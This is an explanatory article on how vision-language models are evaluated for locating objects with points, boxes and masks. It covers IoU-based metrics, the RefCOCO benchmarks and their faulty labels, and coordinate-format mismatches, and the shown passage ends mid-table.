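# How accurately vision-language models locate things with points, boxes and masks

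## Points, boxes and masks, and how each is scored

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes the three parts that most current VLMs share. A vision encoder divides the image into square patches, often 14 to 32 pixels on a side, and converts each into a vector of numbers. A connector maps these vectors into the representation that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the mapped vectors together with the user's question and writes the reply.

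Grounding means linking words to the image region they refer to. For example, a VLM might be given a photograph of two zebras and asked to locate "the left zebra". A phrase like this, meant to pick out one object, is called a referring expression. The location can be given as a point (one pair of coordinates), a bounding box (a rectangle, defined by the positions of its edges) or a mask (the set of all pixels that belong to the object).

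A person or a program can check a point, box or mask against the image. The less often a model's answers are wrong, the stronger the evidence they give that it found the thing it describes. But training a model to connect its words to parts of an image does not automatically make the rest of its text more truthful. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite work that found no causal link between grounding objectives and fewer invented objects in captions and answers.

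### What each answer commits the model to

A point marks one place on the object but doesn't give its size or shape. That is enough for many uses, and *PointRL* (2026) lists a click on a screen, a target for a robot to manipulate and a prompt for a segmentation program. A box adds the object's width and height in the picture, which a program needs to crop the object out, but it also includes any background in the corners. A mask specifies the object's exact outline, and only a mask can be used to measure its visible area.

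Many systems pair the language model with a segmenter that draws the mask. *Seg-Agent* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two-stage arrangement, in which the VLM writes a box or a point and a separate promptable segmenter, such as SAM (the Segment Anything Model), turns it into a mask. In other systems, including LISA, the language model emits a special token instead of written coordinates, and a fine-tuned version of SAM decodes the token's internal representation into a mask. In both designs, the mask score measures the language model and the segmenter together. If the VLM puts its box on the wrong zebra, for example, the segmenter may well outline that zebra very cleanly.

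### Scoring a box

The standard score for a predicted box is intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the human-labelled box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Stanford University's *Generalized Intersection over Union* sets out the arithmetic. The shared rectangle starts at the larger of the two left edges and the larger of the two top edges, and ends at the smaller of the two right edges and the smaller of the two bottom edges. The union is the sum of both boxes' areas minus the shared area. Because IoU is a ratio, doubling every coordinate does not change it.

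Suppose a target box runs from (400, 300) to (600, 400), in pixels from the top left corner of the image. It measures 200 by 100 and covers 20,000 pixels. The model returns a box of the right size, but 20 pixels too far right and 10 too far down. The boxes overlap in a rectangle of 180 by 90, or 16,200 pixels. Their union is 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,200 = 23,800 pixels, so the IoU is 16,200/23,800 = 0.68. A shift of a tenth of the object's width and height lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.68 because the part of the target that the box misses is lost from the intersection, and the background that it covers instead is added to the union.

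Most benchmarks use an IoU threshold to mark each prediction as a pass or a fail. On RefCOCO and its sister datasets, the usual tests of referring expressions, a prediction counts as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5. *BARE* (2026) follows the same rule. Accuracy at IoU 0.5 is the share of predictions that pass. The shifted box passes at this threshold but would fail at 0.75. If a box that matches this target slides two pixels right for each pixel down, it still passes at 0.5 after moving about 36 pixels right and 18 down. The limit is roughly 15 and 7 at 0.75, 5 and 3 at 0.9, and under 3 pixels right and little more than 1 down at 0.95.

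The rule varies in how it treats answers with several boxes. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, defines accuracy on RefCOCO-style sets as the fraction of examples for which at least one predicted box reaches the threshold. This makes no difference when a model returns one box per answer, but it makes the test much easier for a model that returns five candidates.

Mean IoU averages the raw IoU values without applying a threshold, so the shifted box contributes 0.68. *BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of skills that robots need, scores boxes this way and scores points by success rate. Its human volunteers reached a success rate of 95.5% with points on general objects and a mean IoU of 0.83 with boxes. These scores don't show that people point better than they draw boxes, because a point earns full marks anywhere on the object, while a box loses marks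 for every pixel by which it differs from the label.

Human labels also differ, sometimes by a lot. In *ViDoRe V3* (2026), a benchmark for retrieving information from documents, annotators who boxed regions of the same page for the same query agreed at a mean IoU of only 0.497. A model that copied one annotator's boxes exactly would therefore score, on average, about 0.5 against another's, which is the usual pass mark. Objects in photographs have clearer edges than regions of a document page, so this figure does not apply to them, but on any task, box scores above the level at which careful people agree mean little.

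### Scoring points, and answers with several targets

A point hit is a predicted point that falls inside the labelled region of the target. In *PointArena* (2025), whose Point-Bench dataset is a common test of pointing, the region is a pixel mask. Other datasets have only boxes, so a point on the background in the corner of the box also counts as a hit. The shifted box from the example has its centre at (520, 360), well inside the target, so the same error that fails a box at the 0.75 threshold still gives a point hit. A point one pixel inside the edge of the region scores the same as a point in the middle, while a point one pixel outside scores nothing. An older measure, the "pointing game", checks whether the strongest pixel in a heat map of the model's internal responses lies inside the labelled box, so it does not score an answer that the model gave.

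Some requests have several correct targets, such as "point to all the blue cars". For these, *PointArena* requires the number of points to equal the number of targets and every target's mask to contain a point, so a model that finds nine cars out of ten fails the item.

F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of predictions that match a target, with recall, the share of targets that some prediction matches:

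$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Nine correct points for ten cars give a precision of 1, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95. Over a whole dataset, F1 also depends on whether it is computed for each image and then averaged, or computed once from the average precision and recall. *MolmoPoint* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 77.3, a precision of 81.3 and an F1 of 77.8 for Gemini 3 Pro on the PixMo-Points test. Computing F1 from that precision and recall gives 79.2 instead, which suggests that the evaluation averaged the F1 scores of individual images. This method gives an image with one object as much weight as an image with thirty.

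For boxes, F1 depends on the IoU threshold above which a predicted box counts as a match. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports precision, recall and F1 at IoU 0.50, at IoU 0.95 and as a mean over thresholds. Evaluations also differ in how they treat answers they cannot parse. *PinGround* (2026) extracts the boxes from each reply, ignores any other text, and counts a reply without boxes as no prediction, so a model that describes the right object only in words loses recall. *GroundAnything* instead leaves entries blank for models whose output format its evaluation cannot use. Low format adherence (the share of answers that a program can parse in the requested format, right or wrong) can thus appear as a low score in one table and as a blank entry in another. *PinGround* asks only for categories that are present in the image, so its scores do not measure whether a model can report that something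 is absent.

### Scoring a mask

IoU works for masks as it does for boxes, with pixel counts in place of rectangle areas. A mask must match the object's shape, so an answer that is perfect as a box can score lower as a mask. Suppose the object in the example is an ellipse that touches all four sides of its box. The ellipse covers π/4 of the rectangle, or about 15,700 of the 20,000 pixels. A model that returns the perfect box scores 1.0 on a box benchmark, but the same box filled in and submitted as a mask scores 0.79.

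Mask benchmarks such as ReasonSeg, where the query only implies its target, usually report two summary figures. *RSReasoner* (2026) defines both. With *I* for the intersection and *U* for the union in each of *N* images:

$$\text{gIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{I_i}{U_i} \qquad \text{cIoU} = \frac{\sum_{i} I_i}{\sum_{i} U_i}$$

gIoU is the mean of the per-image IoUs. cIoU adds up all the intersections, adds up all the unions, and divides once at the end. Consider a test of two images. In one, the model outlines a large object with an intersection of 90,000 pixels and a union of 100,000. In the other it misses a small object entirely, and the union is 2,000. The gIoU is (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45. The cIoU is 90,000/102,000 = 0.88, and the missed object has almost vanished from the score. Reverse the result, so that the model captures the small object at 0.9 and returns nothing for the large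 one, and gIoU stays at 0.45 while cIoU drops to 0.02.

cIoU also reacts to the size of a mistake. If the model, instead of missing the small object quietly, had painted 50,000 pixels of background in that image, cIoU would fall from 0.88 to 0.59, with gIoU still at 0.45. Something like this happened to *LLM-Seg* (2024), which scored a higher gIoU than LISA on the ReasonSeg validation set and a cIoU about 10 points lower. The paper's explanation is that LLM-Seg tends to include too much around the target, and that a few high-resolution images then dominate the sum. Its cIoU rose once the calculation corrected for image size, which fits that account. LISA itself shows a split on the aerial images of *RSReasoner*: for one type of query its 13-billion-parameter version scores 71 on gIoU and 72 on cIoU for targets that the paper classes as areas, but 52 and 31 for the rest.

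*DR²Seg* (2026) treats gIoU as the primary metric because cIoU favours large objects and varies strongly. gIoU seems the better default for measuring how often a model finds what someone asked for. cIoU measures the share of all the pixels involved that the model got right, which may matter more to someone mapping land cover.

Scoring empty masks requires a convention. *RSReasoner* counts an empty prediction as an IoU of 0 in the average. *FIRM* (2026) adds a rule that the IoU is 1 when the target is empty too. Correctly predicting an empty mask then raises gIoU but adds nothing to either sum in cIoU. Masks can also be scored against IoU thresholds. *InstructPart* (2025) reports the share of masks with an IoU above 0.5, and the average share over the ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The filled-in box, with an IoU of 0.79, would pass six of those ten.

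### Abbreviations with more than one meaning

The "g" in gIoU causes confusion. *RSReasoner* and the survey *Reasoning Segmentation for Images and Videos* (2025) expand it as "generalized", and Hao and colleagues as "global", but all of them mean the plain average of IoU over samples. In object detection, generalized IoU is a different quantity, which Stanford University presents as both a metric and a training loss for boxes. It takes the smallest box that encloses both the prediction and the target, and subtracts from the IoU the share of that box that neither covers.

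Generalized IoU is meant to separate near misses from distant ones, since ordinary IoU is 0 for both. A box of the right size that starts 100 pixels beyond the right edge of the example target has an IoU of 0. The two boxes fill 40,000 of the enclosing box's 50,000 pixels, so the generalized IoU is −0.2, and it would be lower if the box were further away. A negative value must come from the detection measure, because the segmentation average cannot go below 0.

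cIoU has the same problem. *Visual Agents as Fast and Slow Thinkers* (2024) expands it as "complete" IoU while computing the cumulative version defined above. Complete-IoU is also the name of a detection loss, one that adds a penalty for the wrong aspect ratio, as *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) explains. Some papers call the cumulative version overall IoU, or oIoU, a usage that *u-LLaVA* (2023) points out. And mIoU, which looks like plain mean IoU, often stands for an average over object classes, while in *GroundAnything* it heads the columns averaged over thresholds. In the sections that follow, gIoU always means the per-image average and cIoU the cumulative ratio.

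### Wrong object or wrong edges

A single score often doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. In an identification error, the model marks the wrong object, for example by drawing a neat box around the right-hand zebra when the phrase was "the left zebra". In a boundary error, it marks the correct object but puts the edges in the wrong place, as when a box around the left zebra cuts off its legs.

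Mean IoU can hide the difference between a model that draws imprecise boxes and one that sometimes boxes the wrong thing. A model that always finds the object but always draws the shifted box from the example has a mean IoU of 0.68. A model that draws boxes with an IoU of 0.95 for seven objects out of ten, but boxes something else entirely for the other three, has a mean IoU of 0.67. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the first model's accuracy is 100% and the second's is 70%. At 0.75, the first model's accuracy falls to 0% and the second's stays at 70%.

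| Score | Effect of an identification error | Effect of a boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| Point hit | A miss, unless the two objects overlap | None, as long as the point is on the object |
| Accuracy at IoU 0.5 | A miss, unless the two objects overlap heavily | None until IoU falls below 0.5 |
| Accuracy at IoU 0.95 | A miss | A miss for all but tiny errors |
| Mean IoU, gIoU | Contributes 0, or close to it | Lowers the average by the lost overlap |
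| F1 for several targets | One false prediction and usually one missed target | Depends on the IoU threshold |
| cIoU | Grows with the size of the object and of the wrong mask | Grows with the number of wrong pixels |

The easiest way to tell the two errors apart in published results is to compare scores at a loose threshold and a strict one. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports both for a test on the Dense200 dataset in which the query is a marked example instead of a phrase. At IoU 0.50, the paper's own model has an F1 of 91.88 and a competitor, Astra, has 92.04. At IoU 0.95, the paper's model scores 28.42 and Astra scores 12.29. Both models find about the same objects, but Astra draws looser boxes around them.

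Scoring boxes by an IoU threshold doesn't distinguish a poorly fitted box on the right object from a box on the wrong one. A box that covers only the zebra's head may have an IoU of 0.1 with the whole animal, so at any common threshold it counts as a miss, just like a box on the wrong zebra. Telling the two apart requires looking at the answers or testing whether the prediction overlaps a different labelled object. Qi and colleagues read through GPT-4o's failures on their benchmark and attributed its pointing and boxing errors largely to not locating the target at all. The distinction matters because a segmenter or a second look at a cropped image can often tighten loose edges, but a tighter fit doesn't help when the box is on the wrong object.

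## Box accuracy on RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg

RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg use photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined objects from 80 categories. Each test item has a photograph, a referring expression and a labelled box around the target it describes. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5.

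### Where the phrases come from

RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ come from a two-player game described in *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016). The first player sees a photograph with one object outlined and writes a phrase for it. The second player sees the phrase and the photograph without the outline, and clicks on the object the phrase seems to describe. If the click is correct, the players earn points and swap roles. If it is wrong, they get a new object. Every photograph contains at least two objects of the same category, so a category name alone, such as "giraffe", is rarely enough to identify the object.

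RefCOCO players could write whatever they liked. RefCOCO+ added one rule, a ban on location words, so players had to describe what the object looks like. The same giraffe is "giraffe on left" in RefCOCO and "giraffe with lowered head" in RefCOCO+.

Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, built RefCOCOg without a game. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk described a highlighted object, and other workers clicked on the object they thought the description meant. If the click landed inside the object's mask, the description stayed in the dataset. If it missed, another worker wrote a new description, for up to three rounds. Each photograph contains two to four objects of the target's type, and the target's box covers at least 5% of the image. The instructions asked for rich descriptions, whereas the game had rewarded short ones. One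 worker described the giraffe as "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn".

| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions | 142,209 | 141,564 | 104,560 |
| Objects | 50,000 | 49,856 | 54,822 |
| Photographs | 19,994 | 19,992 | 26,711 |
| Average length in words | 3.61 | 3.53 | 8.43 |
| Location words | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |

Counts for RefCOCOg vary between papers. *Grounding Referring Expressions in Images by Variational Context* (2017) gives 95,010 expressions for 49,822 objects, exactly 5,000 fewer objects than the original paper. It also notes that the dataset has no open test split. The missing objects are probably the test set that Google held back.

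In both procedures, a second person checked the phrase with a click. Like a point hit, the click confirms that the person found the object, but it doesn't test the box, which comes from COCO's own annotations.

### The test splits

About half of the targets in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ are people, so each dataset has two test sets. TestA contains photographs with several people, and testB contains photographs with several objects of another kind. RefCOCO has 10,834 expressions for validation, 5,657 in testA and 5,095 in testB, and the figures for RefCOCO+ are nearly the same. All the targets from one photograph go either to training or to testing.

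RefCOCOg can be partitioned in two ways. The first partition, from Google, divides the data by object, so a model can be trained on one zebra in a photograph and tested on the zebra beside it. The second divides the data by photograph, as *Learning to Assemble Neural Module Tree Networks for Visual Grounding* (2018) explains. Most work on boxes uses this later partition, known as the UMD split, according to *Towards Unifying Reference Expression Generation and Comprehension* (2022). Papers commonly report scores on eight evaluation splits, three each for RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ and two for RefCOCOg, along with their plain average.

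### Current scores

In 2016, the best fully automatic system in *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* reached 67.6% on RefCOCO testA and 55.2% on testB by ranking boxes that a separate object detector proposed. The same system scored 74.0% and 76.6% when it chose among human-labelled boxes instead. Poor candidate boxes therefore lowered its testB score by 21 points, nearly as much as the 23 points it lost by choosing wrongly among the human-labelled boxes.

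Models have scored near 90 since 2023. CogVLM-Grounding, a 17-billion-parameter model from that year, averages 90.28 over the eight splits in the comparison by *CoEvolve* (2026), which presents a new grounding method. The highest recent averages are only about two points higher. One is the "RefCOCO avg" of 92.5 that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports in its model card for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model announced in April 2026 (Alibaba Cloud, *Qwen3.6-27B*). This is presumably accuracy at IoU 0.5 over the usual splits.

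The largest independent comparison is *FindIt* (June 2026), which ran nine models through one evaluation program. It drew 1,000 queries from each of six splits: testA and testB of both RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, the RefCOCOg test set, and another RefCOCO test set from an older Google partition. It reports F1 at IoU 0.5, using whichever of several output formats worked best for each model across its referring-expression tests.

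| Who ran the test | Model | Score | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Qwen) | Qwen3.6-27B | 92.5 | RefCOCO average |
| Developer (Qwen) | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92.3 | RefCOCO average |
| Developer (Qwen) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.0 | RefCOCO average |
| Developer (Qwen) | Qwen3.5-27B | 90.9 | RefCOCO average |
| Developer (*CoEvolve*) | CoEvolve | 92.4 | Accuracy at IoU 0.5, eight splits |
| Outside run (*CoEvolve*) | Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5 | Accuracy at IoU 0.5, eight splits |
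| Outside run (*FindIt*) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.3 | F1 at IoU 0.5, six splits |
| Outside run (*FindIt*) | Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5 | F1 at IoU 0.5, six splits |
| Outside run (*FindIt*) | GLM-4.6V-Flash | 84.3 | F1 at IoU 0.5, six splits |
| Outside run (*FindIt*) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.3 | F1 at IoU 0.5, six splits |
| Outside run (*FindIt*) | InternVL3-8B | 78.1 | F1 at IoU 0.5, six splits |
| Outside run (*FindIt*) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7 | F1 at IoU 0.5, six splits |
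| Outside run (*FindIt*) | Gemma-4-E4B | 71.2 | F1 at IoU 0.5, six splits |
| Outside run (*FindIt*) | GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | F1 at IoU 0.5, six splits |
| Outside run (*FindIt*) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3 | F1 at IoU 0.5, six splits |

Every RefCOCO query has exactly one target, so F1 equals accuracy as long as a model returns one box per query. Extra boxes lower F1, which seems to have happened with InternVL3. When *FindIt* asked InternVL3 for plain text, the model had an F1 of 78.1 and a mean IoU of 70.5. With output in JSON, a structured data format, F1 was lower, at 65.2, but mean IoU was higher, at 75.8. Several boxes per query would produce that pattern, because *FindIt* computes mean IoU only from the box it matches to the target.

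The top and bottom halves of the table mostly cover different models. Qwen's card gives no RefCOCO figure for the two outside models it lists, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemma4-31B, so it doesn't show how Qwen compares with other companies' models on this benchmark. As of early October 2026, there appear to be no public RefCOCO scores for the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released that autumn. The closest substitutes are GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their scores shouldn't be assumed to apply to their successors.

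Most of the models tested in *FindIt* locate people more accurately than other objects. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 91.5 on RefCOCO testA (people) and 85.2 on testB (other objects). GPT-5.4 scores about the same on both, at 64.6 and 64.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 does slightly better on other objects.

### Wrong objects and loose boxes in these scores

A predicted box can be quite imprecise and still count as correct. In *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues measured the targets in the validation and test sets, taking size as the square root of area. By this measure, no image in the three datasets is larger than about 640 pixels, and the smallest RefCOCO target is 105 pixels. If a target that small is square, a box of the correct size can be 19 pixels too far right and 19 pixels too far down and still have an IoU above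 0.5. Models that draw reasonable boxes therefore lose most of their points by choosing the wrong object.

RefCOCO+ bans location words, so comparing its scores with RefCOCO's gives a rough measure of how hard it is to pick the right person or object. The two datasets cover largely the same objects in the same photographs, so a model has to draw nearly the same boxes in both. From RefCOCO to RefCOCO+, Qwen3-VL-8B drops from 91.5 to 87.5 on testA and from 85.2 to 79.4 on testB. Gemini 2.5 Flash loses 12 points on testA and 10 on testB. Most of this loss therefore probably comes from picking the wrong person or object when the phrase describes appearance alone. RefCOCO+ also has more faulty labels, which accounts for part of the gap.

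The lowest score in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 of 31.3, has a different explanation. Its mean IoU is 37.5. If all its failing boxes had missed the target completely, the mean IoU could not exceed 31.3, even if every other box were perfect. If the passing boxes averaged an IoU of 0.75, the failing ones must have averaged about 0.2. Many of the failing boxes overlap the target without fitting it, which suggests boundary errors or a coordinate mismatch at least as much as confusion about the phrase. *FindIt* could parse 99.4% of Claude's replies, so unreadable answers are not the cause.

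Such a mismatch is plausible because the evaluation program has to assume a scale for each model's coordinates. *FindIt* treats coordinates from GPT-5.4 and Claude as pixels in the input image and those from Gemini and Qwen3-VL as positions on a normalized grid. The 25-point gap between Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5.4 is far too large to be due to chance, but it depends on these assumptions as well as on the models.

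### Faulty labels and the ceiling

Chen and colleagues checked the validation and test sets by hand and found faults in 14% of the items in RefCOCO, 24% in RefCOCO+ and 5% in RefCOCOg. The faults include typos, phrases that do not match the labelled object, and misplaced boxes. One RefCOCO expression is just the word "yellow".

CogVLM-Grounding scores 88.55 on RefCOCO+, although 24% of the benchmark's items are faulty. It could score at most 76 if it failed every faulty item, so it must pass most of them. A misspelt word seldom makes it unclear which object the writer meant, and an imprecise label can still overlap a good prediction by half.

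The researchers then removed the faulty items and rescored the models. Every model improved, by between 1.57 and 3.08 points. Their figures can also be used to calculate how a model did on the removed items. On RefCOCO, CogVLM-Grounding passed 92.44% of 21,586 items, or about 19,954. On the cleaned set, it passed 94.58% of the remaining 18,532, or about 17,528. It therefore passed about 2,426 of the 3,054 faulty items, or 79%.

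| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation and test items | 21,586 | 21,373 | 14,498 |
| Faulty items | 3,054 | 5,201 | 675 |
| CogVLM-Grounding, all items | 92.44 | 88.55 | 90.67 |
| CogVLM-Grounding, cleaned set | 94.58 | 91.43 | 92.36 |
| Its implied score on the faulty items | 79 | 80 | 56 |
| Rough ceiling on all items | 97 | 95 | 98 |

The last row estimates the score of a model that gets every sound item right and does as well as CogVLM-Grounding on the faulty ones. These ceilings are approximate, since a better model might recover more of the misspelt phrases. They average between 96 and 97 over the eight splits, so a model at 92.5 has about four points left to gain rather than 7.5. The best models still fail on some sound items, and CogVLM-Grounding missed more than 8% of the cleaned RefCOCO+ set.

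Cleaning also narrowed this model's gap between RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ from 3.9 points to 3.2. Most of the extra difficulty of phrases without location words therefore remains after the bad labels are removed.

The faults affect the models' scores much more than their ranking. When Chen and colleagues re-scored five model versions, the order stayed the same on all three datasets, but the size of the gains varied, from 1.96 to 2.81 points on RefCOCO. Two models that are equally good on sound items could therefore differ by almost a point on the original test because of how they handle the faulty ones.

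### Training on the datasets and their photographs

Each dataset comes with a large training split, about 120,000 expressions for RefCOCO alone. Training on it is legitimate but changes what the score means. Chen and colleagues report results for OFA-L, an older multimodal model, with and without fine-tuning on each dataset. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 85.13 to 89.85 on RefCOCO, from 77.56 to 85.06 on RefCOCO+ and from 79.25 to 84.77 on RefCOCOg.

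Those gains of 5 to 8 points are larger than the effect of cleaning the labels. On the cleaned sets, the fine-tuned version still leads by 4 to 7 points, so its advantage did not come mainly from learning to reproduce faulty labels. But it may have learned these players' habits, such as their clipped phrases and choice of details, as well as a general skill. The scores do not measure how much of the gain would carry over to other people's photographs and phrases.

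Exposure can also be indirect, because RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ took their photographs from COCO's training set, a standard source for training object detectors. A vision system trained on the full set may have seen a RefCOCO test photograph with the correct boxes, though without the referring phrases. This would help mostly with drawing the box, and less with choosing which object a phrase describes. To avoid this overlap, *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) trained its detector only on COCO's validation photographs.

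The three datasets also divide their photographs into training and test data separately, so a photograph in one dataset's test set can be in another's training set. *LOCUS* (2026) counted such cases in Ref-L4, a harder test that Chen and colleagues built partly from the cleaned evaluation sets. Of the Ref-L4 items on COCO photographs, 12,085 use photographs that are also in a training split of the RefCOCO family, and 7,804 do not. A model trained on all three training splits has therefore seen the photographs for about 60% of these items.

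*CoEvolve* trained its model only on RefCOCOg's training split and reached 92.41, 2.93 points above its own run of Qwen3.5-9B. The training data contained no RefCOCO or RefCOCO+ phrases, but it could still have included some of those datasets' test photographs unless the developers filtered them out.

*LOCUS* deals with the problem by reporting every comparison twice, once on all items and once on those whose target object is in no training split. The photograph may still have appeared in training with a question about a different object. The two scores are still a better basis for comparison than one overall average, and a developer can produce them without collecting new data. The method only works when researchers can inspect the training data, so outsiders can't apply it to models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

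### What one or two points near 90 can show

One percentage point on RefCOCO's combined validation and test sets is about 216 expressions. If the expressions were independent, a score of 90 on all 21,586 would have a 95% sampling margin of about ±0.4 points. The margin would be about ±0.8 on testB's 5,095 expressions and ±1.9 on a sample of 1,000. The true margins on the full sets are somewhat wider, because the 21,586 expressions describe only 7,596 objects, and a model that gets a scene wrong tends to fail on several expressions about it.

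With the 6,000 queries in *FindIt*, a score near 90 has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B differ by the same amount, so their average scores do not establish which is better. Because both models answered the same queries, comparing them query by query could be more precise, but this requires the individual answers. Changing the output format also moved the score of Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning mode between 84.8 and 87.2 on the same benchmark.

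Differences between evaluation programs can be larger than that. *CoEvolve* measured 89.5 for Qwen3.5-9B, while *FindIt* measured 86.5. The choice of splits explains little of this gap, since CogVLM-Grounding averages 90.2 on the five splits common to both averages and 90.3 on all eight. Sampling could account for about one point, leaving about two to be explained by the prompt, the output format, the image size, the treatment of extra boxes and the program that parses the answers. *LOCUS* found a smaller discrepancy, measuring 94.04 for the released LocateAnything-3B on RefCOCO testA, where another paper had reported 93.23. In *GroundAnything*, local runs of BAGEL and DeepSeek did not reproduce the reference results for boxes, so the paper used published scores instead.

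So a lead of one or two points near 90 is weak evidence that one model is better if the two scores come from different labs. The ranking of a model with 92.5 on its model card and one with 91 from someone else's evaluation could easily reverse if one team ran both.

The same lead is stronger evidence when both scores come from one developer's table. Qwen3.6-27B scores 1.6 points higher than Qwen3.5-27B, a model of the same size that was presumably tested with the same procedure. The eight splits contain more than 57,000 expressions, so even allowing for repeated objects, the gap is probably a real improvement on this test rather than chance. Accuracy at IoU 0.5 can't show whether the improvement comes from better reading of the phrases, tighter boxes in borderline cases or more training on similar data. Qwen3.6-27B also scores 0.2 points higher than Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has almost 15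 times as many parameters, but that difference is too small to rank them.

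## Coordinate order, scale and syntax as sources of error

A VLM usually writes a box as four numbers, but the numbers alone don't show which convention they follow. Either x or y may come first. The numbers may give two opposite corners or a centre with a width and a height, in pixels or on a fixed scale. If an evaluation program uses the wrong convention, it counts a correct answer as a miss.

### One box under seven conventions

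In a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high, the earlier example target runs from (400, 300) to (600, 400). A model that puts y first outputs the top, left, bottom and right edges, so its correct answer is [300, 400, 400, 600]. A program written for x-first order parses the same numbers as left, top, right and bottom, and reconstructs a box from x = 300 to 400 and y = 400 to 600. This box touches the target at one corner but shares no area with it, so the IoU is 0.

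The table shows other ways to write the same correct box and the IoU each one gets if a program reads it as corner coordinates in pixels, with x first.

| Convention | Correct answer | IoU after the fixed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Two corners in pixels, x first | 400, 300, 600, 400 | 1.00 |
| Two corners in pixels, y first | 300, 400, 400, 600 | 0 |
| Top left corner, width, height | 400, 300, 200, 100 | 0 (right edge lies left of the left edge) |
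| Centre, width, height | 500, 350, 200, 100 | 0 (same problem) |
| Two corners, normalized to 0–1000 | 625, 625, 938, 833 | 0 (box lies below the photograph) |
| Two corners, normalized to 0–1 | 0.625, 0.625, 0.938, 0.833 | 0 (box is smaller than a pixel) |
| Two corners in pixels of a copy resized to 644 by 476 | 403, 298, 604, 397 | 0.92 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-4 put y first, while most other models put x first. The examples in the *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025), on another open VLM, write coordinates as decimals between 0 and 1. Dataset labels usually define a box by one corner, a width and a height, as *ExpVG* (2025) notes, so developers often have to convert them. The paper compared three box formats in training and found that the two-corner format had the best average rank, whether the numbers were decimals or integers.

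Coordinate formats can also differ between versions of a model. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL gives positions in pixels of its input image, which its developers say helps it learn the real size of things. *FindIt* interprets the coordinates from the next version, Qwen3-VL, as positions on a normalized grid. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a study of how models name objects in unusual settings, contradicts the developers by describing Qwen2.5-VL's boxes as normalized to between 0 and 1.

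The last row of the table shows an error that is easier to miss. Qwen2.5-VL resizes every image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, and for this photograph the nearest multiples are 644 and 476. A program that ignores the resizing still gets an IoU of 0.92, which passes a threshold of 0.9 but not 0.95. Larger mismatches lower IoU much more, to 0.57 if all four coordinates of the example box are 5% too large and to 0.34 if they are 10% too large.

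High-resolution images can produce much larger mismatches than that. *FindIt* reports that OpenAI's models shrink an image to fit a square of 2,048 pixels, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 shrinks it to about 1,568 pixels on the long side. If a program sends GPT-5.4 an image 4,096 pixels wide and reads the returned coordinates as pixels of the original image, every box will have half its correct width and height and be half its correct distance from the top left corner. RefCOCO's photographs are too small for this to happen.

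### A search for each model's format

*FindIt*, the source of the independent RefCOCO comparison in the previous section, deliberately varies the convention. It covers thirteen datasets and four kinds of task: detecting named categories, locating objects from referring expressions, finding a particular object shown in a second picture, and detecting objects across video frames. It draws 1,000 queries from most of the evaluation splits. It tests nine models, three closed (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and six open.

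The benchmark tests seven box representations. Four use either two corners or one corner with a width and height, each with x or y first. The other three are a centre with a width and height, all four corners as a plain sequence, and all four corners with labels. The requested output is either plain text or JSON with the coordinates under a key such as "bbox_2d", "box_2d", "bbox", "bounding_box" or "coordinates". Another version of the prompt specifies no box format.

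The search for each model's best format has three stages. The first tries every representation on Pascal VOC, a detection dataset with 20 everyday categories, using 50 queries for open models and 20 for closed ones. The second takes the best JSON representation and tries different keys in it. The third runs the best plain-text format, the best JSON format and the unspecified prompt on the full datasets, and reports the one with the highest average F1 for each kind of task.

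Twenty of these queries contain only about 40 labelled objects, so an F1 near 50 has a margin of roughly 15 points either way. That is precise enough to tell which coordinate order a model normally uses, but not to rank two JSON keys that differ by five points. The third stage also chooses the winning format on the same queries used for the published score, which biases the results slightly upwards. The scores therefore show how each model performs with the best format found, and a user who picks a format without testing it may get much lower scores.

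### What changes when the prompt asks for another format

The table gives F1 at IoU 0.5 from the first stage, with one category per query. The last column gives format adherence across the four formats shown.

| Model and output | Corners, x first | Corners, y first | Corner and size, x first | Centre and size | Format adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, JSON | 74.6 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 96–98% |
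| InternVL3-8B, JSON | 80.2 | 7.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 98–100% |
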